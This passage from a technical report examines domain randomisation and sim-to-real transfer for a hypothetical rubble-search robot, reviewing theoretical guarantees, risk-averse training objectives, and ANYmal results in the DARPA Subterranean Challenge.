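Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, prove that with enough data the fitted distribution converges to the real values and its spread shrinks to zero. The proof requires, among other things, that some simulator setting reproduces the real system exactly and that the recordings distinguish that setting from all others. If the recordings don't, the estimate converges to a set of settings that explain them equally well.

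The paper is theoretical. For practical evidence, Fickinger and colleagues cite earlier methods such as DROPO, which fits both the averages and the spread and has transferred better on standard benchmarks than hand-set uniform ranges.

The shrinking spread can be a problem for a rescue robot. If the team records the robot for many hours on the dry concrete of its test hall, the fitted friction range will narrow around the values for dry concrete, and the policy will have little or no practice on wet dust. The recordings are much more useful for properties of the robot itself, such as its mass, motor delay and joint friction. The team could fit those to data and keep wide ranges for the floor, the air and the debris, which it can't measure in advance.

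### Effects that the simulator lacks

Randomising a property only changes the size of effects that the simulator already includes. Sadeghi and Levine's drone, for example, flew through an opening in a wall and then crashed into a glass door that reflected the corridor behind the drone. Glass had been one of the random wall textures in training, but the training corridors contained no door that reflected its surroundings, so adding more textures would not have taught the drone that an open corridor might be a reflection.

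The same applies to the six doubtful slabs. Varying the friction, height and slope of a rigid floor only teaches the robot to cope with slippery, uneven floors that always bear its weight. Jakobi's hypothesis that an incomplete simulation is good enough may be true for effects that resemble noise, such as small vibrations. It is false for a slab that breaks, because the robot should respond by stepping back, and training on a solid floor never rewards it for doing so, however much noise is added.

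Random variation may partly stand in for an effect the simulator lacks. Extra joint friction can imitate some of the resistance in worn gears, and random pushes can imitate a foot slipping on a loose stone. This is reasonable when the substitute disturbs the robot in a similar way and calls for the same response. Otherwise, someone has to add the effect to the simulator.

One way to do this without writing new physics is a *residual model*, a network trained to predict the difference between the simulator's next state and the real one. The simulator adds this correction at each step. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend residual models when the simulator's basic assumptions are wrong, for example when it treats a flexible body as rigid, because tuning its existing parameters may have little effect. Researchers have used them to model friction, flexible parts and the air forces on fast drones.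 A residual model for weak floors would need recordings of real slabs sagging and breaking under a robot. The team could collect some on purpose-built test floors, but covering every kind of damage would be hard.

### Ranges for the rescue robot

The values below are invented for illustration. They are meant for a simulator that already includes floors that can sag and break, since the world generator sets the strength of the six slabs.

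| Property | Illustrative range | When the value changes | Reason for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction under each foot | 0.2 to 1.0 | From one patch of floor to the next | Includes wet plaster dust, with a margin |
| Mass of the robot | 48 to 55 kg | Each episode | Measured at 50 kg, plus water, mud or extra equipment |
| Motor delay | 2 to 12 ms | Each episode | Laboratory measurements, with a margin |
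| Available motor torque | 75% to 100% of normal | Falls along the route | Battery tests at different charge levels |
| Response to speed commands | 60% to 140% of normal | Each episode | Legs respond differently on rubble and on level floor |
| Lidar and camera delay | 0 to 100 ms | Varies slightly with each reading | Timing tests on the robot's computer |
| Error in measured distance | Up to 5%, in the same direction for 0.5 to 10 s | Several times per episode | Real errors persist from one reading to the next |
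| Missed obstacles | Up to 30%, for as long as 2 s each | Several times per episode | Tests with partly hidden debris |
| Dust clouds | Up to three, lasting 5 to 60 s | Several times per episode | Clouds may hang in a doorway |
| Sideways push | Up to 100 N for 0.2 s | At random moments | Changes the speed of a 50 kg robot by up to 0.4 m/s |

The team would start with values near the middle of each range and widen the spread while harmful failures stay below the chosen limit. It would compare each new policy with the previous one on level floor and on rubble, and stop varying any property that makes no difference when varied.

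Drawing each parameter independently makes dangerous combinations rare. If friction and torque each fall in the worst fifth of their range in 20% of episodes, both do so in only 4%. But some problems tend to occur together in reality, such as a low battery and stairs near the end of the route. The simulator should therefore lower the torque along the route as the battery drains, and some episodes should place wet dust on the stairs when the battery is weakest.

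## What randomised training can and cannot guarantee

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves that randomised training can work in the real world without any real data. The proof's assumptions suit a robot arm better than a robot in a collapsed apartment block.

### The simulator as a set of possible worlds

Chen and colleagues treat the simulator as a set of M possible worlds, one for each combination of settings. One world may have slippery floors and slow motors, another rough floors and fast motors. They assume that one of these worlds is the real one, though nobody knows which. Training draws every world with the same probability. They also assume that training finds the policy with the highest average return over the set, but a real training run may end with a worse one.

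The theory measures how much the policy loses because nobody knew the real world in advance:

loss(π) = J_real(π*) − J_real(π)

Here π* is the best policy for the real world, which a team could train if it had a perfect simulator. Chen and colleagues call this difference the sim-to-real gap. It is distinct from the performance gap, which is the difference between one policy's returns in simulation and in the real world. A robot that never leaves its starting point has a performance gap of zero but a large sim-to-real gap, because a better policy would have searched the building.

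### How the loss grows with the length of the mission

Let H be the number of steps in a mission. The robot earns between 0 and 1 at each step, so the loss can't exceed H. For a policy with memory, Chen and colleagues prove that

loss ≤ constant × D × √(M³ × H × log(MH))

where D limits how long the robot needs to get from any state to any other. Leaving aside the logarithm, this limit grows with the square root of H. If a mission takes four times as long, the limit on the total loss doubles and the limit on the loss per step halves. A policy trained in a single wrong world has no such protection. It can repeat the same mistake at every step, so its loss can grow in proportion to H.

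The result depends on whether the robot has memory. A robot with memory that detects its feet slipping can change its gait after about one step, while a robot without memory may use the wrong gait for the whole mission. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that training on disturbances improved their policy with memory but made the one without memory worse.

If every two worlds differ clearly in at least one situation, the robot can work out which world it is in, and the limit on its loss grows with H only as a power of log H. Without that condition, the square root is unavoidable. Chen and colleagues prove that, for any policy, there is a set of worlds in which it loses at least about √(DMH). For example, a robot might have M gaits that all earn an average of 0.5 per step, except for one that earns 0.5 + ε. To find the better gait, the robot has to try each one about 1/ε² times, or M/ε²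 tries in all. If ε is about √(M/H), that takes the whole mission, and the robot loses about ε at most steps, which adds up to roughly √(MH).

These results describe how the loss grows, but they don't give a useful figure for a particular robot. Suppose the rescue robot makes 50 decisions a second for two minutes, so H is 6,000. Suppose also that M is 1,000 and D is 100 steps. With the unknown constant set to 1, the upper limit is nearly a billion, although the robot can't lose more than 6,000. The limit would fall below H only for a mission lasting about 250,000 years. The theorem gives good reasons to use randomisation and memory, but a team couldn't use this limit in a safety case.

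### Mistakes the robot can't undo

The limit D exists only if the robot can always recover, meaning that in every world in the set it can get from any state to any other within D steps on average. Chen and colleagues point out that this is realistic for many tasks. For example, a robot arm can always move back to an earlier position.

They also prove that the assumption is necessary. In their counterexample, the robot in effect faces M identical doors that lock behind it. Behind one door it earns 1 at every step, and behind the others it earns nothing. Each world in the set has a different good door. Even the best policy can only guess, so with ten doors the average loss is about 90% of H. Randomised training doesn't help, even though it includes every arrangement, and neither does memory, because the robot learns whether it chose the right door only after the door has locked.

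Chen and colleagues don't discuss damaged buildings, so applying their theorem to the rescue robot is an inference. If one of the six doubtful slabs breaks, the robot falls to the storey below and can't climb back, so no finite D exists and the square-root guarantee no longer applies. Smaller events break the assumption too, because the robot can't repair a cracked slab, restack a toppled debris pile or undo a person's injury. This problem can go unnoticed in simulation because the simulator returns the robot to the start after every fall, which nobody at the real site can do beyond 25 m.

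If the robot tests each slab with one foot first, as the monitor for sagging requires, it can reverse some of these choices. It can also remember the results and use them in later choices. The guarantee still doesn't hold, because a slab may hold one foot and break under the whole robot.

### When the real building is not in the set

The theorem also assumes that one of the simulated worlds matches the real one exactly. If every simulated floor is rigid, none of those worlds matches the apartment block, so the theorem does not apply there.

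Fickinger and colleagues work out what remains of the guarantee in this case, for a simulator fitted to real recordings:

real loss ≤ loss in the fitted simulator + 2H²Δ

(Their theorem has a 4 instead of the 2, but the proof supports the smaller number.) Δ is the largest difference, over all situations and actions, between the simulated and real probabilities of what happens next. It is 0 if the probabilities always match and 1 if, in some situation, the simulator and reality share no possible outcomes. When H is 6,000, the second term is below the maximum loss only if Δ is less than 1 in 12,000. If a type of slab breaks 30% of the time in reality but never in the simulator, Δ is at least 0.3.

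A policy can still work when this formula gives no guarantee. The formula is based on the single worst mismatch between simulation and reality, even if the robot never encounters it, and treats its effects as building up at every step. Truong and colleagues trained a policy in a simulator that did not model legs or forces, and their Spot robot still reached every goal in a real lobby. But the lobby had a sound floor, whereas the worst mismatch in the apartment block is on the robot's route.

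### The cost of wide ranges

Real ranges of friction or delay contain infinitely many values, so the chance of drawing exactly the real world is zero. Chen and colleagues therefore ask how often training draws a world close to the real one. For this case, they prove that

loss ≤ constant × (A / ν + L × ε)

where ν is the probability of drawing a world within a distance ε of the real one. A grows with the square root of H, apart from a logarithm, and also depends on D and the complexity of the set. L limits how quickly the policy's return changes between neighbouring worlds.

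The division by ν comes from averaging over worlds. Suppose some simple exploring policy loses at most C in every world. The trained policy has the best average return, so its average loss can't exceed C. But its losses may be uneven. If the real world is one of 1,000, the trained policy could lose 1,000 × C there and nothing elsewhere.

Widening the ranges raises this limit. If the team doubles the width of ten independent ranges, and every value in a range is equally likely, the chance of drawing a value near the real one halves for each property. The probability ν falls by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the main term of the limit becomes 1,024 times as large.

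That figure is an upper limit on the loss, not a prediction of how the robot will perform. Doubling the ranges may leave the real robot's behaviour unchanged, or improve it. If the real friction lay outside the old range, ν may have been zero, in which case the theorem gave no guarantee and widening the range creates one. The theorem also doesn't account for the difficulty of training. Chen and colleagues assume that training always finds the best policy, but Tiboni and colleagues' robot arm learned nothing useful from very wide ranges.

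The loss can concentrate in one unusual world, as another example from the same paper shows. A robot repeatedly chooses between two actions. The first always earns 0.5. The second earns 1 in a single favourable world and less than 0.25 in all the others, so trying it once in any of those loses more than 0.25 compared with the first action. If there are more than 4H unfavourable worlds, the losses from a single try, added up across them, exceed the most the robot could gain in the favourable one. The best policy on average therefore never tries the second action. If the favourable world is the real one, the robot earns only half of what it could have.

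The formula also requires the policy's return to change only gradually between similar worlds, and weak floors can violate this requirement. A 50 kg robot crosses a slab that can carry 51 kg but falls through an almost identical one that can carry 49 kg.

### Six slabs and a rare hazard

A simple calculation shows how training for average performance can go wrong even when the training set includes the real building. All the figures are invented. A fall carries a penalty of 1, and a detour around a slab carries a penalty of 0.05. The robot can't tell weak slabs from sound ones, a safe detour is always available, and each slab is a separate decision.

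If a share p of the training slabs fail, the expected penalty for crossing a slab is p. The best policy is to cross when p is below 0.05 and to take the detour when p is above it. With 2% weak slabs in training, the robot should therefore cross every time. If the site matches the training worlds, the robot gets over all six slabs with probability 0.98⁶, or about 0.886. If 30% of the slabs on site are weak, the same policy succeeds with probability 0.7⁶, or about 0.118.

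Training found the best policy for the worlds it was given, so it has not failed here, and the real building may have been among those worlds. Suppose two particular slabs out of the six are weak. With 2% weak slabs, the generator produces exactly that pattern in about one world in 2,700, so it has almost no influence on the average. With 20% weak slabs, the pattern appears in about one world in 61. A regret-based generator can drift to a share as low as 2% by itself.

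The table shows what different changes would do on a site where 30% of the slabs are weak.

| Change in training | What the robot does | Chance of avoiding a fall |
|---|---|---|
| None: 2% weak slabs, no way to detect them | Crosses all six | 11.8% |
| Visible cracks on 60% of weak and 20% of sound slabs | Avoids cracked slabs | 46.4% |
| A sensor that flags 95% of weak and 5% of sound slabs | Avoids flagged slabs | 91.3% |
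| A fall costs 3 instead of 1 | Avoids all six | 100% |
| 20% of training slabs are weak | Avoids all six | 100% |

The last two changes work because the robot's choice between crossing and taking a detour depends on the penalty for a fall multiplied by how often falls happen. A small change, such as doubling the share of weak slabs from 2% to 4%, doesn't alter the robot's behaviour because crossing still has a lower expected penalty than a detour.

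Both changes also make the robot avoid sound slabs. Six detours carry a total penalty of 0.30. If only 2% of the slabs on site are weak, crossing all six slabs instead carries an expected penalty of about 0.11, less than half as much. In a search, the detours delay help to survivors.

With the good sensor, the robot avoids most of this waste, making only about two detours on the dangerous site. The sensor also makes the frequency of weak slabs in training matter much less. An unflagged slab has a 0.1% chance of being weak in the training worlds and a 2.2% chance on site. Both are below the 5% threshold, so the robot should cross in either case. If the robot has only visible cracks to go on, an uncracked slab on site has an 18% chance of being weak, and the robot crosses it when it shouldn't.

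### Training for the worst cases

A team could instead change the training objective. *Worst-case* training chooses the policy with the best result in the least favourable world. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) lies between the average and the worst case, because it averages results over only the worst share of missions, such as the worst tenth. The table shows these objectives applied to the six slabs, still with 2% of slabs weak in training.

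| Objective | Cost of crossing all six | Cost of six detours | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all missions | 0.11 | 0.30 | Cross |
| CVaR, worst half | 0.23 | 0.30 | Cross |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 1.00 | 0.30 | Detour |
| Worst case | 1.00 | 0.30 | Detour |

Crossing leads to a fall in 11.4% of missions, so every mission in the worst tenth ends in a fall. If only 0.1% of training slabs were weak, falls would occur in 0.6% of missions and the average loss in the worst tenth would drop to 0.06, so the robot would cross again. CVaR therefore still depends on how often the generator produces the hazard, though less than the average does.

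Worst-case training doesn't depend on how often the floor breaks in the training worlds, only on whether it breaks in at least one of them. But if the set contains worlds in which any piece of floor may break, the worst case on every route is a fall, and the best policy is to stay outside. Someone has to exclude hazards that are possible but far-fetched, and that decision determines how cautious the robot is.

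As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, looked for a less drastic form of caution. They keep the reward and the safety cost separate, so that training maximises the average reward while the average cost stays within a budget. Ordinary randomisation can meet the budget in simulation and exceed it on the real robot, because no simulator is exact and because the average hides the bad worlds. Their method adds a penalty wherever the simulators disagree:

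1. The robot takes an action in its own simulated world.
2. The program simulates the same action from the same state in n other worlds with different settings.
3. It computes the variance of each part of the predicted next state and adds the variances together to get v.
4. It replaces the safety cost c of that step with c + λv, where λ sets the degree of caution.

The policy then learns to avoid situations where the simulators' predictions differ. A proof by As and colleagues shows that the policy will stay within the budget in reality if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the mismatch between simulation and reality. In all three simulated tasks used to test the number of extra worlds, policies trained with eight or more stayed within the budget. Using up to 32 slowed training only slightly.

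The researchers also tested the method on two real robots, running five trials per policy on a remote-controlled car and ten on a four-legged Unitree Go1. Policies trained with the penalty stayed within the safety budget on both robots. Policies trained with ordinary randomisation exceeded it by a wide margin, although they had met it in simulation. The Go1 did about as well at its task with either method, while the car drove more slowly with the penalty and did better because it stopped overshooting its target.

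They also tried RAMU, an earlier method that trains with risk measures from the same family as CVaR. With RAMU, the Go1 followed its commands in about 12% of trials and fell in the rest, whereas it never fell with the penalty method. They used RAMU's default settings, so more tuning might have helped. Still, the result shows that training with a risk-averse objective doesn't guarantee a safe robot.

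The size of the rescue robot's penalty depends on what varies between the simulators. If only some include weak slabs, their predictions differ when the robot steps on one, and the penalty discourages the step. If all of them have rigid floors, they make the same wrong prediction, so the penalty is zero at the most dangerous point on the route. The proof excludes this case by assuming that the penalty covers the real mismatch, which nobody can check from simulated data alone. The budget also applies to the average cost, so a policy can stay within it even if the robot falls in a small share of missions.

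### Guarantees for new buildings

*PAC-Bayes* bounds address a more practical question. If a robot does well in N training worlds, how badly could it do on average in new ones? The name combines "probably approximately correct" with Bayes, because the method starts from a prior. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, adapted these bounds to robots:

1. The team chooses a prior P₀, a probability distribution over policies, before looking at any training worlds.
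2. It draws N worlds independently from one distribution and uses them to train a new distribution P. The robot picks its policy at random from P.
3. It scores each mission between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and averages the scores.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the average cost in new worlds from the same distribution is then at most

average cost in training + √{ [ KL(P‖P₀) + log(2√N / δ) ] / (2N) }

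The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far training has moved the policies from the prior. A large divergence raises the limit because the policies may fit those particular N worlds too closely. Training on more worlds lowers the limit.

Suppose a robot has no failures in 1,000 training worlds, KL is 10 and δ is 0.01. The formula gives an upper limit of 9.7% on the failure rate in new worlds, and a tighter version, which Majumdar and colleagues use for their final figures, gives 1.9%. Both limits are usable, unlike those from the set-of-worlds theory. If only harmful failures score 1, the same calculation gives a separate limit on the rate of harmful failures.

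Majumdar and colleagues trained obstacle-avoidance policies for a small drone in 1,000 simulated worlds and obtained a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%. In a netted test area, the real drone got through 18 of 20 new obstacle courses. This agrees well with the guarantee, but 20 flights are too few to confirm it. The drone received simulated depth readings, so the flights tested its real movements without real sensor errors.

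The guarantee applies only to worlds drawn from the same distribution as the training worlds, so even an excellent limit obtained in generated buildings with sound floors does not apply to the six slabs.

Majumdar and colleagues extend the method to new distributions that differ from the old one by at most a known amount, B. Their formula adds B to the limit on the cost. If the share of weak slabs rises from 2% to 30% on a route with six slabs, B is about 3.5, measured by KL divergence. Since the cost can never exceed 1, the extended guarantee then gives no useful limit. It is useful for small, measurable shifts, but nobody has measured how generated ruins differ from real ones.

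The worlds must also be drawn independently. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), a review, stresses that a meaningful guarantee depends on the statistical properties of the process that generated the data. If a generator picks worlds based on the robot's failures, the draws are not independent. The team can still train with such a generator, as long as it then computes the limit on fresh worlds from a fixed generator.

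*Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning by Combining Generative Models* (2021) describes a method that uses generated worlds only to choose the prior, then computes the limit on the failure rate from real environments. The guarantee then applies to real buildings, but it needs a fair number of them. With 20 damaged buildings, no failures, a KL of zero and δ at 0.01, the tighter formula still gives an upper limit of 29%. Few teams could collect even 20 detailed scans of collapsed apartment blocks, and those would be a random sample only if access didn't depend on how badly each building was damaged.

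### What recordings of the real robot add

Theory gives a clearer reason to use recordings of the robot itself. Fickinger and colleagues showed that, under suitable conditions, offline domain randomisation, which fits the randomisation ranges to such recordings, eventually finds the real values. They also calculated how much this tightens the bounds on the loss.

With uniform randomisation over M worlds, training draws the real one with probability 1/M, so the limit contains a factor of M. Suppose the fitted distribution instead gives the real world a fixed share α of the probability, such as one half. The factor becomes 1/α, or 2. For a finite set of worlds, the limits compare as follows, leaving out constants and the recovery time D:

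| Set of worlds | Uniform randomisation | Fitted to recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Every two worlds clearly differ | M³ log(MH) | M² log(MH) |
| Some worlds may be nearly alike | √(M³H log(MH)) | √(MH log(MH)) |

With 1,000 worlds and α at one half, each limit is 500 times smaller. For the two-minute mission above, the limit falls from nearly a billion to about two million, still far above the maximum loss of 6,000. The comparison supports fitting the ranges, but it doesn't guarantee how well the resulting policy will perform.

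The proof shows that some number of recordings is enough to reach any chosen α below 1, but not how many a team needs. It still assumes that the real world is in the set and that the robot can always recover. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Fujinami and colleagues that, for linear systems, domain randomisation eventually uses data as efficiently as any method can. A walking robot is not a linear system, because the forces on it change abruptly whenever a foot touches the ground.

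With limited data, the fitted range may also shrink around a wrong value. Fickinger and colleagues counter this by adding a reward for keeping the distribution wide. In a small simulated test, they estimated four masses in a robot arm. The reward reduced the error from 6.19 to 1.44 with 20 recorded runs, and from 3.35 to 2.28 with 40. The error with the reward was larger with 40 runs than with 20, which suggests that chance played a part. The test did not measure how well a robot performed with the estimated masses.

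When the rescue team narrows a range by fitting it to recordings, it raises the chance that training samples a world close to the real one. This partly offsets the drawback of wide ranges elsewhere. The share of weak slabs still needs a wide range because recordings from sound floors contain no information about it.

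## What robots trained on generated terrain have done in the field

Robots that learned to walk in simulation have crossed mud, snow and rubble that their simulators could not reproduce. These results are the strongest practical argument for training on generated worlds, and many come from ANYmal, a four-legged robot made by ANYbotics. The version that won the best-known competition in this field weighed 55 kg, slightly more than the hypothetical rescue robot in this report.

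### A teacher, and a student that walks blind

Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, trained ANYmal to walk without a camera or lidar. The robot had only the sensors in its joints and body, so it had to work out the shape of the ground from the way its legs moved. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the simulated robot never learned to climb a slope or a step, so the researchers split the training into two stages.

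The first stage trains a *teacher*, a policy that exists only in the simulator. The teacher receives the exact height of the ground at nine points around each foot, the friction, the contact forces, and any push on the body. No real robot has this information, and it makes learning much easier. The teacher's network compresses the terrain information into a short summary, which it uses to choose an action.

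The second stage trains the *student*, which later runs on the real robot. It receives only the robot's own measurements, but it has two seconds of them to draw on. Training repeats three steps:

1. The student controls the simulated robot.
2. For each situation the robot gets into, the program computes the teacher's summary and action.
3. The program adjusts the student to reduce

   loss = (teacher's action − student's action)² + (teacher's summary − student's summary)²

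The second term trains the student to infer the terrain from recent movements. For example, a foot that stops in mid-swing has probably hit a step. The finished robot lifted a trapped foot higher on the next swing, although nobody had programmed it to. Memory also helped the simulated robot walk straight against a sideways push of 50 N. It strayed 35.5% less with two seconds of measurements than with a single reading.

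### Terrain that gets harder as the robot improves

The generator produced hills, steps and stairs, each described by a few numbers such as step height. Lee and colleagues adjusted these numbers during training, a method called a *terrain curriculum*. They defined the *traversability* of a terrain as the share of time steps in which the robot moves in the commanded direction faster than 0.2 m/s. The generator looks for terrain with a traversability between 0.5 and 0.9:

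1. It starts with a set of terrains, which may be random or nearly flat.
2. Simulated robots try each terrain several times, and the program measures the traversability.
3. Terrains that often fall within the target range get a high weight.
4. The program draws a new set, choosing highly weighted terrains more often, and shifts some of their numbers slightly.
5. It also keeps earlier terrains in storage and reuses them, so that the robot doesn't forget what it has learned.

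Suppose the robot has a traversability of 0.97 on 8 cm stairs, 0.7 on 14 cm stairs and 0.1 on 25 cm stairs. The generator then produces mostly stairs of about 14 cm until the robot masters them, and moves on to higher ones. The teacher did much worse in the tests when it trained on terrain drawn evenly from the full range, because it often fell early and learned little from the attempt.

This curriculum teaches a robot to cross difficult ground, but a rescue team would have to train it separately to stop at ground it shouldn't cross. A robot that correctly stops at the edge of a hole isn't moving forward, so the terrain gets a traversability near zero and tends to drop out of training.

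### Adding a map of the ground

A blind robot has to touch an obstacle before it can react, which makes it slow. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave ANYmal a height map of its surroundings, built from lidar or depth-camera readings. They kept the teacher, the student and the terrain curriculum, but the student also had to learn when not to rely on the map.

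During training, the program shifted the map's points sideways and changed their heights. Some of these errors changed at every step, while others stayed the same for a whole episode, as many real errors do. In 60% of episodes the map was fairly good, in 30% it had large offsets, and in 10% it was practically useless. The student's network combines the map with its memory:

estimate of surroundings = summary from memory + α × features of the height map

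The network computes α, a set of numbers between 0 and 1, from recent measurements. When the map doesn't match what the legs encounter, α can fall, and the robot walks almost as if it were blind.

Miki and colleagues tested this by covering the sensors. The robot bumped into the first stair, adjusted its gait and climbed the rest. On the way down it landed hard but kept its balance. They also placed a foam block in its path, and the map showed the block as solid. The robot prepared to step onto it, but its foot sank in and the network lowered its estimate of the ground's height. This worked because the floor just below the foam was firm. If one of the six slabs in the invented building broke, the robot would detect the mistake only as it fell.

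In controlled tests, the blind controller began to fail at steps of 20 cm, while the new controller, which used the map, reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 cm. Its top speed on flat ground was 1.2 m/s, compared with 0.6 m/s for the blind controller.

The researchers first built the simulated stairs from a grid of heights, which can't represent a perfectly vertical surface. The policy learned to use the slightly sloping edges, so it transferred poorly to real stairs. Building the simulated stairs from boxes solved the problem.

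### How far the robots walked

Two ANYmal robots first used Lee and colleagues' blind controller in competition in February 2020, on an underground urban course. They completed four 60-minute missions without a locomotion failure, and descended a staircase with a slope of about 45 degrees. Outdoors, robots using the same controller crossed mud, moss, snow, running water and loose rubble. In a forest where both were tested, an older, conventionally designed controller often failed when the robot met branches, mud or thick vegetation.

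Miki and colleagues took their robot on a 2.2 km mountain hike in Switzerland, with 120 m of climbing and slopes of up to 38%. It finished in 78 minutes, about the time a hiking guide suggests for people, and never fell. The team stopped only to reattach a shoe and change batteries. In the 2021 final of the underground competition, four ANYmals with this controller walked a total of 1,738 m without falling.

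These distances are impressive but still short for estimating rare failures. If falls happen independently and at a constant rate per metre, a robot that falls once every 580 m on average would still have a 5% chance of covering 1,738 m without falling. Such a robot would fall on about 10% of 60 m routes of the same difficulty. Adding the hike to the total lowers the 10% to about 4.5%. The true fall rate may be far lower, but the recorded distances can't show that.

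The result is surprising because Lee and colleagues trained the robot only on rigid ground. They conclude that engineers may not need to simulate the full variety of the physical world. One likely reason the robot can handle soft ground is that such ground affects its legs in much the same ways as the terrain used in training. A foot sinking into mud produces joint readings much like those of a foot stepping onto lower ground, and a foot caught in a bush resembles one caught on a step. The robot can also correct itself quickly, because the network runs 400 times a second and each leg takes little more than one step in that time.

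Walking therefore comes close to meeting the conditions of Chen and colleagues' theory, because the simulator contains situations similar to the real ones and most mistakes are small enough to recover from. The simulator contains nothing similar to a breaking slab, and a mistake there is too large to recover from.

Later work has extended training in simulation to other robots and higher speeds, such as Miller and colleagues' work on Spot and Seo and colleagues' on humanoids. Both ANYmal papers remain common starting points, and *T-GMP* (2026), on humanoids walking over varied terrain, cites both. For a search in rubble, however, long runs without a fall matter more than top speed.

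### The Subterranean Challenge

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) organised the Subterranean Challenge, a three-year, $82 million competition for robots that explore underground spaces. The final took place in September 2021 in a Kentucky cavern, on a course that combined a mine tunnel, an urban station and a natural cave. Teams had 60 minutes to find 40 objects, including mannequins, backpacks and mobile phones. They scored a point for each object they identified correctly and located to within 5 m. Only one person per team could direct the robots.

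*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) reports that CERBERUS, which used the ANYmals, and CSIRO Data61 both scored 23 points. CERBERUS won because it had reported its last object earlier. MARBLE scored 18, Explorer 17, CoSTAR 13 and CTU-CRAS-NORLAB 7, and the last two teams scored 2 each.

The top six teams all used four-legged robots, but five of them used Boston Dynamics' Spot instead of ANYmal. Spot's leg controller is proprietary, so Spot's results are not clear evidence for or against training on generated terrain. The tie also shows that a team could score just as well without ANYmal's learned controller.

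The table shows what CERBERUS's four robots did in the scored run.

| Robot | Time on the course | Distance | Share of time operating | Objects scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal 1 | 57 min | 240 m | 31.1% | 8 |
| ANYmal 2 | 60 min | 687 m | 69% | 8 |
| ANYmal 3 | 47 min | 311 m | 34.1% | 1 |
| ANYmal 4 | 50 min | 500 m | 57.5% | 6 |

None of these robots fell, but two of them were out of action for about two thirds of their time on the course. ANYmal 1 spent part of that time trapped by an obstacle that closed a passage after a robot had gone through. After trying for a while to get past, the robot switched to a recovery routine that retraced its steps, but the obstacle blocked that way too. Only the supervisor could cancel the routine, but that part of the course had no Wi-Fi, so the robot stayed there until the end. The supervisor didn't realise that it was still working.

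ANYmal 4 got stuck in almost the same way but within radio range, so the supervisor cancelled the routine and sent it elsewhere. In the invented apartment block, the robot would be stuck out of radio range, like ANYmal 1, if debris closed one of the three doorways behind it more than 25 m from the entrance.

### What stopped the robots

MARBLE, which finished third, describes its run in *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023). Its two Spots and two wheeled robots explored about half of the course. The table lists the main failures that both teams report.

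| What happened | Main cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| An ANYmal caught a foot in a railway track during a practice run | Walking, hardware | The motors drew too much current and the robot shut down |
| A Spot slipped on rock in the cave | Walking | It fell, then lost track of its position |
| A passage closed behind ANYmal 1 | Navigation, communications | It was stuck for the rest of the run |
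| ANYmal 4's planner kept choosing a gap between two traffic cones that was too narrow | Navigation | A second planner stopped the robot each time, which cost time |
| A scaffolding pole disappeared from ANYmal 2's height map | Mapping, delayed commands | It was stuck against the pole for about 20 seconds |
| The Spots' lidar could not see stairs leading down | Sensing | They didn't go down the stairs |
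| A white corridor offered cameras nothing to recognise | Mapping | CERBERUS's shared map became distorted |

Two of the seven problems began with the legs. The foot caught in the railway track matches a limit that Miki and colleagues state, that their controller can't free a leg from a narrow hole. It also shows that a robot can fail without falling. By the definitions used for the rescue robot, the Spot's fall and the contact with the pole are harmful failures, although neither injured anyone. The other problems left part of a mission unfinished.

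The supervisors were a bottleneck too. ANYmal 4 sent 30 gas reports within five minutes because the team had set its detection threshold too low. CERBERUS's supervisor had to work through them while directing the other robots, and the team scored no points between minutes 15 and 33. The robots placed only three of the eight radio relays they carried to extend the network. Tranzatto and colleagues attribute this partly to the supervisor's workload, since the robots couldn't decide on their own where to drop the relays.

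Both teams' walking robots steered themselves for most of the run. CERBERUS's supervisor assigned each robot an area and a time limit, usually let it explore by itself, and sent it to a particular point when necessary. MARBLE's supervisor intervened manually five times, never because the route planner had failed. People helped more with finding objects. Of the 18 objects MARBLE found, the robots located 11 without help. The supervisor corrected the positions of two and found the other five by watching the robots' video.

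### Learning to walk and learning where to go

ANYmal's learned controller follows a commanded speed and direction, but its training didn't cover whether the robot should go that way. Lee and colleagues point out that their blind robot would walk off a cliff if someone commanded it to. The later version has a height map, but Miki and colleagues warn that it may still step off an edge when it can't see the ground beyond, because the policy acts as if the surface continues.

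In the final, conventional software chose the routes. One planner built a graph of reachable places and selected paths that would reveal new areas. A second planner checked each path against the terrain and stopped the robot when the path was unsafe. It used learned estimates of how difficult each movement would be, which made the robots walk around high rails instead of over them. CERBERUS's victory therefore supports combining learned walking with conventional planning and a human supervisor. It is no evidence that a navigation policy trained in generated buildings would have found its way through the course.

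Teams that used Spot divided the work in a similar way. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025), which describes CoSTAR's system, reports that Spot accepts speed commands and avoids nearby obstacles by itself. CoSTAR's engineers considered this insufficient for long missions or unknown environments, so they added their own mapping and route planning.

The invented rescue robot needs to both walk and navigate well. If it walks safely through 99% of missions but navigates successfully in only 70%, at most 70% of missions can succeed. Good results on the one flight of stairs would be little evidence that it can avoid the weak slabs or find a way out when a doorway closes. The indoor navigation policies tested by Jestel and colleagues succeeded much less often on unfamiliar types of map, even though their simulated robot never had to keep its balance.

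The CERBERUS engineers list 86 full days of field tests in mines, caves, bunkers and training sites between 2018 and 2021. In the final year they tested at least once a month, and after each test they searched the recordings for faults. Although the walking policy needed no further training on real data, the engineers spent years correcting the complete system in places like those it would explore.

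### Real emergencies

The Kentucky course had smoke, darkness, slippery rock and falling objects, but it was a staged test with mannequins. Some studies with "real-world" in their titles also describe staged missions. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), for example, describes 16 search missions that re-create the conditions of the Subterranean Challenge. The operators could drive a robot remotely, give it waypoints, direct its exploration or leave it fully autonomous.

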